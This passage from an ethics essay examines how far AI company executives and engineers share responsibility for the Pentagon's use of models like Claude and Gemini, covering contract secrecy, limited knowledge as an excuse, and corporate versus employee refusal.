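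A recruit asked to sign a similar pledge should find out what it would require if her employer took a contract like Google's. If she would not resign or refuse the work in that case, she should ask for narrower wording or not sign.

### Not knowing how the military uses a model

Even Anthropic does not know what the Pentagon does with Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot see the military's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing the restrictions in its contract. Google's customers can run its model Gemini on equipment cut off from the internet, including for Top Secret work. Turner writes that Amodei still does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

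On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, a person's responsibility depends on what she knew or should have known. Ignorance is a good excuse for someone who had no reason to suspect anything and no way to find out. But as Turner writes, "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", and executives who accepted terms under which they would never find out have a poor excuse.

Armies have good reasons to keep their operations secret, and no company can expect to read a commander's messages. But executives could ask for an auditor with a security clearance, or for a summary afterward of the kinds of tasks the military had used their AI for. If the Pentagon refused both, they would know they were relying entirely on its judgment, and could decide whether it deserved that trust.

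An engineer did not negotiate the contract, so she is less responsible for the secrecy, but she still knows roughly what the contract allows. If the military used Gemini to help select a target and killed a family by mistake, she would not have known about the strike, but she would have known that her work might contribute to one. She is responsible for continuing to take that risk, and more so if she works on the military version than if she improves the model's French.

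The contract terms matter morally even though nobody outside the Pentagon can check whether officials follow them. If officials used Claude for autonomous killing while Anthropic's restrictions were in force, they would have deceived the company, and its engineers would have a strong excuse. If officials used Google's AI the same way and Google's contract allowed it, Google's engineers would have a weaker excuse, even though they would have seen no more of what officials did than Anthropic's engineers.

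### Refusal by a company and by its staff

A company that refuses can withhold a whole model, which no ordinary employee can do. But the Pentagon can replace companies too. OpenAI announced its deal the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. Michael said the Pentagon would "never again" rely on a single AI supplier. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from the two uses that its terms forbade. It probably did much less to keep the Pentagon from pursuing those uses with other models, though it made both a matter of public debate.

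A company that refuses also spends its investors' money and risks its employees' jobs. Anthropic's investors and staff bore these consequences though most of them did not make the decision, whereas Turner mainly risked his own career. But a company's refusal protects employees who could not safely refuse alone. Because Amodei had already refused, an engineer on a work visa at Anthropic did not have to choose between her conscience and her right to stay in the country.

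An engineer's red lines may differ from her employer's, however. Anthropic offered Claude for offensive cyber operations, and its rule on mass surveillance protected only Americans. Turner copied that limit in his petition to Dean to improve its chances, and later regretted doing so. An engineer from Italy or India might reasonably want her family protected too. A pacifist at Anthropic has as much reason to ask for other work as one at Google.

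Managers can also reverse a company's refusal, as Google's did seven years after publishing their principles. People seem to remember staff protests for longer. Pentagon officials still hesitated over Google in 2026 because its employees had protested in 2018.

Employees have the most influence when managers believe they will leave. The 600 people who wrote to Pichai, like the signers of the 1945 petition, are not known to have threatened to stop work if they were ignored. Turner doubted that a large group could make such a threat credible, because managers could offer its most valuable members big bonuses to stay, and once a few had accepted, the rest would lose confidence in one another. He therefore relied almost entirely on Dean, so his plan failed when Dean did not do what he hoped.

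A middle course would be for a few dozen people with scarce skills to agree privately on the terms they could not accept, and to tell management before it signs a contract. They would need to trust each other, and each would need to be able to afford to quit. Senior researchers at AI companies are often rich enough to quit, so they have a stronger duty to go first than the junior colleagues who sign petitions.
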